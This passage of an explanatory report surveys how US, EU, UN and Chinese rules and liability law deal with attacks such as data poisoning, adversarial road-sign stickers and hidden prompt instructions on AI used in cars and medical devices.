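The National Academies contrast the 97% accuracy they report for the best image model on ImageNet with a common target for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough. The 97% figure appears to include cases where the correct label is only among the model's five best guesses, since Bunzel lists 91% as the best result on the same test. In aviation, the one-in-a-billion target usually refers to failures per hour of flight, not per picture.

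Even so, better training alone cannot close a gap this large. To get from a 3% error rate to below one in a billion, engineers would need eight independent checks that each miss 10% of errors. Finding eight truly independent checks would be extremely difficult.

The committee proposes that developers list the situations a system may meet, including attacks, and set stricter accuracy targets where errors would do more harm. A car might need far greater accuracy near a pedestrian crossing than in an empty car park. Stricter targets would correct a weakness of ordinary training, which tends to sacrifice accuracy in rare situations for better results in common ones. A separate team should collect its own test data, so that it doesn't repeat the developers' oversights.

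No such list can be complete for a car on a public road, so the committee also wants developers to keep detecting new situations after launch, collect data on them and retrain the system. As with spam filters, retraining gives attackers a chance to poison the model.

The National Academies released the report in October 2025, but it reflects knowledge as of the end of 2024 and covers physical systems, not chatbots. Much of it proposes research rather than methods that engineers have already shown to work. One recommendation can be adopted without waiting for that research. It calls for an independent body to investigate accidents and near misses, and for developers to be required to fix the known causes in systems already in use.

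## What regulators require

Few laws cover spam filters and recommenders, and neither needs a regulator's approval before people use it. US law mainly targets attackers. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 penalises deceptive senders, and a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans buying and selling fake reviews.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts, could add to the risks their services create. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will also require the makers of most software products, including packaged spam filters, to deal with security flaws.

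Vehicles and medical devices face stricter rules, but regulators wrote many of them with ordinary computers in mind.

| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Attacks on the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| US section 524B, for connected medical devices | Binding since March 2023 | Covered only by a general duty to keep devices secure |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft, and not binding even when final | Several named |
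| UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity | Binding in the EU, Japan and elsewhere | False satellite signals named, altered signs not |
| UN Regulation 185, on automated driving | Awaiting adoption | Covered only by a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk |
| China's GB 44721, on automated driving | Issued, binding from July 2027 | Covered only by a general duty to argue that the system is secure |
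| Article 15 of the EU's AI Act | Binding for medical devices from August 2028 | Poisoning and adversarial examples named |

### Connected medical devices

In December 2022 the US added section 524B to the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act. It covers any "cyber device", which is a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be "vulnerable to cybersecurity threats" (FindLaw, *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*). The requirements do not apply to applications submitted before 29 March 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

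The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and issue patches, with critical ones released as soon as possible. It must also supply a software bill of materials, a list of the device's software components. Breaking these rules is a prohibited act under the same law (MedDeviceGuide, 2026).

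Researchers found shared libraries in cars, and medical devices use them too. When someone discovers a flaw in one, a hospital can use the bill of materials to check which of its devices contain that library. But section 524B does not require a list of training data, so a manufacturer could comply without knowing that someone had poisoned its model. The section does not mention adversarial examples, but its duty to keep the device secure is broad enough for the FDA to ask about them.

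The law also leaves out many older scanners and pumps, unless the manufacturer changes them in a way that requires a new application. The unencrypted link that Mirsky's team tapped was part of a hospital's own network. A separate rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires US hospitals to protect electronic patient information.

The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that manufacturers map out possible attacks, test the device against them and tell users how to run it securely. This guidance is not binding and is written for software in general. The FDA reissued it on 3 February, partly to match new rules on manufacturers' quality systems, according to RAPS.

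The FDA covers attacks on learned models in separate draft guidance from January 2025, which lists data poisoning, evasion and model theft among the threats to consider. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finish this guidance in the fiscal year ending September 2027 and to draft advice on generative AI in the same period.

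### Clinical software that is not a device

Section 524B applies only to products that legally count as devices, and the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some clinical software from that category. Software that advises health professionals is excluded if it does not analyse medical images or signals, and if the professional can review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. A model that marks tumours on scans is therefore a device, but a program that reads a patient's notes and suggests a treatment to a doctor may not be. The exclusion would not apply if the program gave the same advice directly to the patient.

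The exclusion from device law makes more sense for ordinary errors than for attacks, because it relies on the doctor to review the reasons for a recommendation. A doctor may notice when those reasons are poor, but they will look sound if a hidden line in a referral letter has falsified the patient's history.

Some products are hard to classify. Utah waived its own professional conduct rules for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals, but a state cannot decide whether the system is a device under federal law. That question was still open in April, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026).

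For generative AI devices, the FDA is considering tests modelled on how clinicians qualify. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026) explains that a device would first have to pass benchmarks for medical knowledge, safety and communication, and then perform well in realistic clinical conditions. Exams for doctors do not cover attacks such as instructions hidden in white text on a white page, so the FDA would have to add tests for weaknesses that people do not have.

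### Vehicle security under UN rules

UN Regulations 155 and 156 apply in countries that have adopted them under a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards. The EU, the UK and Japan belong to that agreement, but the US and China do not.

Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have an approved system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, and to assess the risks for each type of vehicle. The EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes compromised servers, forged messages on a car's internal network and tampered updates, so it covers the route Kaspersky's researchers took. It also includes false satellite signals and a magnet used to mislead a gearbox sensor.

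The list does not include altered road signs or learned models. Manufacturers must also consider other relevant risks, so an approval authority could ask about stickers on signs, but the regulation does not set a standard for how well a car must resist them.

Two industry standards leave a similar gap. ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but misreads its surroundings, and it leaves deliberate attacks to security standards. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can make a vehicle misread it without touching the electronics, so the manufacturer's security and safety teams could each assume that the other is handling the problem.

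Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering and to check whether each one affects safety. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. These rules protect well against forged or interrupted updates, but they rely on the manufacturer to notice if a genuine update makes the model worse.

### UN rules on automated driving

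In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, and would have to monitor their vehicles after sale and record safety data. The automated driving system would have to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

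The rules have two versions. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model that countries write into their own laws, and Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The legal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation 185, which will fail if more than a fifth of the agreement's members do so. It therefore remains pending until the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

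In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology. Seven governments and blocs, including the US, China and the EU, have already proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

### Driverless cars in the United States

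US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve the vehicles before they go on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but include no test of how well driving software recognises a stop sign. The agency's 2022 advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

NHTSA can act once a problem appears. Companies have to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, and the agency can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. A security flaw can count as a defect, as in the Jeep recall of 2015. These powers work better for faults that show up in ordinary driving than for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

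From model year 2027, a binding U.S. Commerce Department security rule bars passenger cars whose automated driving or connectivity software comes from companies with specified links to China or Russia. The rule could keep out a supplier acting for a hostile state, but it does not make American machine learning models harder to fool.

States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California has required companies seeking a permit to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false commands.

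### China's rule for a lost connection

China has dealt most directly with the failure that apparently stopped Baidu's taxis in Wuhan. On 30 July 2026 it issued GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for cars that can drive themselves, either with a driver ready to take over (Level 3) or without one in set conditions (Level 4). The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

According to 凤凰网科技, the version sent for approval in June required the car to respond sensibly using its own systems if its connection became unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. Such a rule protects against jamming as well as accidental outages, but cars that responded by stopping in a fast lane would still cause the problem seen in Wuhan.

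Models that already have approval would get until 1 August 2028 to comply, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026), which described the draft.

A manufacturer also has to prepare a safety file that supports its safety claims with evidence. The Shanghai newspaper IT时报 reports that the file must cover cybersecurity as well as equipment failures and misread surroundings, and that the company must update it whenever it enlarges the fleet, enters a new area or changes the software. A long record of test miles is not enough, which fits Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about test driving. A Baidu company was among the companies that helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

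*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide prepared with the help of language models, lists separate mandatory standards on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which apply to new vehicle types submitted for approval since 1 July 2026. It also lists draft guidance on the security of AI in cars, which came out in November and will not be binding.

Shanghai has added rules for driverless test and demonstration cars. Operators must send staff to a stranded car within 15 minutes, and one remote safety officer may oversee at most three cars. If all three cars needed help at once and each took 30 seconds, the last would wait one minute. A fleet with that many officers could cope with a city-wide power cut, but it would save much less on labour.

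### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as choosing job applicants, assessing credit, running critical infrastructure and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The second is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, which includes most diagnostic software. Ordinary spam filters and film recommenders are in neither group.

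Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. The article doesn't name prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in a model's input is an input designed to cause a mistake.

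How much protection is "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards that are still unfinished. The article's general duty concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", and it is unclear whether that term includes a clinic that may submit images to an insurer's model but alters them to get paid.

An amendment known as the AI omnibus postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the requirements for stand-alone systems were due to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

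| High-risk system | Original date | Present date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's general application date remains 2 August 2026 (SRD Rechtsanwälte, *Digital Omnibus AI*, 2026). Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

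Article 2 of the Act exempts vehicles covered by EU approval law from most of its requirements, including Article 15. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules. The Act will therefore directly require a hospital's scan-reading software to resist adversarial examples, but a robotaxi's sign-reading software will face no such legal requirement until the Commission writes one. The law firm COBALT nonetheless includes vehicles among the products due to comply in August 2028.

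### Late rules and heavy rules

Some critics say that protection arrives long after the products do. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices grew by about 160 entries between the end of 2025 and September 2026, while its guidance on attacks against them was still a draft. Experts quoted in Geller (2026), *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, blamed hospitals' exposure to hacking on regulatory failures, lack of money and industry consolidation. New rules alone will not give a hospital the money to replace an old scanner that a regulator calls insecure.

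The EU's delay is meant to give standards bodies time to explain how developers can comply, according to Data Protection Report (2026), and developers who follow the published standards will be presumed to meet the law. If Article 15 were enforced without those standards, companies would have to guess what "appropriate" means. Meanwhile, hospitals are buying software that no one has been required to test against Article 15.

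Regulated companies complain about cost and delay. People in China's industry told IT时报 that smaller companies may abandon highly automated driving because they cannot afford the safety files and simulations. More cars could then depend on a few suppliers and share the same faults. But the robotaxi company Pony.ai told the newspaper that one national standard would save it from repeating tests in every city.

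Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a driverless fleet would cover a billion miles a year at half the death rate of human driving. At the 2013 US rate, human driving would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, so postponing the fleet by a year would lead to about five more deaths. Suppose also that the delay is needed for a security measure that cuts the yearly chance of an attack killing 500 people from 2% to 1%. The measure would save five lives a year on average for as long as the fleet ran, while the delay would happen only once. Apart from the 2013 death rate, these figures are illustrative. Nobody knows the real chance of such an attack, and a measure that cut it by a hundredth of a percentage point would take a century to save as many lives as the delay lost.

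In medicine, the case for speed is strongest for people who struggle to see a doctor. The Next Web cites an estimate that links about 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of such lapses to the renewal process. Multiplying the two figures would greatly overstate what automatic renewals could achieve, because patients also stop taking medicines over cost or side effects, and the pilot covers only some drugs.

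Doctronic's evidence of safety is a test in which its system matched clinicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. The test did not include an attacker. A slow, supervised launch would let some patients benefit while the company gathered better evidence, but under the pilot's plan, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals in the final phase.

### Who pays after an attack

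A court can order a convicted attacker to pay compensation, but a gang abroad is unlikely to pay, so the victim usually needs someone else to claim from.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a recognised self-driving car pays people injured in a crash the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. It may limit its liability if the owner made forbidden software changes or failed to install a safety-critical update, but the Act contains no such exception for attacks by outsiders.

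In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defective product injures someone, the fact that a hacker exploited the defect does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update. How courts will apply these rules to learned models is unsettled, because every known model can be fooled by some input and judges will have to decide how much resistance to such inputs people are entitled to expect.

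In September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion that applies existing traffic and product liability law to crashes involving automated vehicles. It lets victims claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. A proposed traffic law would also hold manufacturers responsible for traffic violations committed while the car drives itself. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* mentions no special rule in either text for crashes caused by an attacker.

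The US position is much less settled, because liability depends mainly on state law. If a hidden instruction in a letter led a clinic's model to recommend the wrong drug, the patient might sue the doctor for trusting the recommendation, the clinic for poor security or the developer for a defective product. Each could blame the others or the attacker, and a court would have to decide whether the attack was foreseeable and whether reasonable precautions would have stopped it. Published experiments make it harder for a developer to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

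Federal law also blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. Most AI-enabled devices reach the market by an easier route, which generally gives their makers less protection from lawsuits. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its system to the standard of a physician, so an injured patient would have a policy to claim against.

Victims also need evidence, which the operator or manufacturer usually holds. China's top court says judges can order companies to hand over complete driving records if the records are needed to find the cause of a crash. Courts can also order disclosure under the EU directive. They can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the victim shows that one is likely. The victim does not have to prove that someone attacked the system, which matters when an attack looks like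 an ordinary mistake.
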